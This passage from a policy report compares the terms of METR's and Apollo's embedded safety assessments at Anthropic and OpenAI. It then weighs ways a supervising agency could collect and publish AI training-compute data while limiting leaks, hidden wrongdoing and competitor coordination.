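| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
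| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports, but staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Evaluator's response | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions, or a refusal to confirm, limit its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Accounts of METR's agreement with Anthropic mention no such right, but SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

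Neither company designed these terms for auditing compute. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR might therefore learn how many chips a project uses but be unable to publish the number.

If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo assessor that chips the company lists as idle were training a model, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found proof elsewhere, such as in machine logs. If the engineer were not on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with something serious to report might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask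 to speak to other staff and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. Anthropic's terms are better for METR, mainly because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

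The most useful feature of both agreements is that evaluators can say publicly when a redaction matters. METR had already tried this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages left out of the public version, commented on the redactions and tried to mark the conclusions that relied on private evidence. This gave readers who could not see the passages an outside opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable.

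### Four ways to reduce exposure

A supervising body can reduce what rivals learn by choosing what it collects and when it publishes. The table rates four designs against three ways disclosure can fail.

| Design | Leaks from the agency | Secrecy claims that hide wrongdoing | Figures that help competitors coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry totals | Little protection if the agency holds each company's figures | Poor | Good with many companies, poor with two or three |
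| Delayed publication | No protection during the run | Fair, but the facts emerge late | Good for dates, weaker for long contracts |
| Separate public and confidential filings | Little protection | Good only if someone checks the claims | Depends on the public part |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Good if most records stay with the providers | Good for rented chips, none for owned ones | Good if the agency publishes nothing |

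Industry totals conceal individual companies' figures only if enough companies are included. Suppose three developers hold 100,000, 300,000 and 600,000 chips, and the agency publishes a total of one million. The largest can subtract its own chips and learn that the other two hold 400,000 together. With only two companies, each would learn the other's exact figure. A total also hides misconduct. If the smallest developer secretly doubled its cluster and the agency later included the extra chips, the total would rise by only 10%, and readers could not tell who was responsible.

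An agency could delay publishing a run's dates and compute until the developer releases the model, or until a year after training ends if that comes first. Without the one-year limit, a company could prevent publication by keeping the model for internal use. For the invented developer, the deadline would be 30 November of the following year.

The agency would still hold the plans when they would be most valuable to a rival. Confidential filings sometimes leak: Reuters saw Anthropic's draft prospectus before the company published it, though the regulator may not have been the source. An agency can limit the damage from a leak by collecting prices and model designs only when it needs them.

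Delaying publication also makes it harder for competitors to coordinate. Belfield argues that sharing information with the public or a government, unlike private exchanges between selected rivals, should not raise competition concerns. That may be right in law, but published figures can still weaken competition. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual concrete suppliers' prices, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably helped the suppliers avoid undercutting each other. AI developers who could see each other's planned capacity might similarly hold back purchases to keep prices high. Or they might rush to train first, which would worry a safety regulator more.

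Oregon's drug law lets companies mark their own information as secret. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The drug industry, citing the state's annual report, put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023, and Oregon had not released any of the information. The state's lawyer said the lawsuit might have influenced this restraint. Some of the claims were surely valid, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing had little reason to fear that the state would publish it.

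A supervising agency could require a reason for each secrecy claim, check a random sample of claims, and let claims expire when the model is released. It could also appoint an outside reader, as Anthropic did with METR. The confidential version of a disclosure still helps to prevent wrongdoing if the agency reads it, because the agency can investigate without publishing anything.

A cloud provider already knows from its billing records who rented its chips, how many, where, for how long and at what price. These facts may still be trade secrets, because a company can share a secret with a supplier that must keep it confidential. But the provider learns nothing new by reporting them, and the records do not contain the developer's code or training data.

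The agency need not copy all of this into a database that someone might steal. It could ask providers to report only contracts large enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Even at full speed in the 16-bit format, an H100-class cluster needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

The hypothetical reservation supplies 216 million, so the provider would report it when the developer signed the contract. The limit would be 14 million in the 8-bit format. A developer could stay below either limit by splitting its order among several providers, so the agency would also need a way to add up each customer's contracts.

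Some providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic and trains its own models, so Anthropic already has to trust Google with information about its capacity. The agency's request would not make that problem worse. If a developer owns its chips, the seller's invoice shows only the purchase, so the agency must get the hours of use from the developer.
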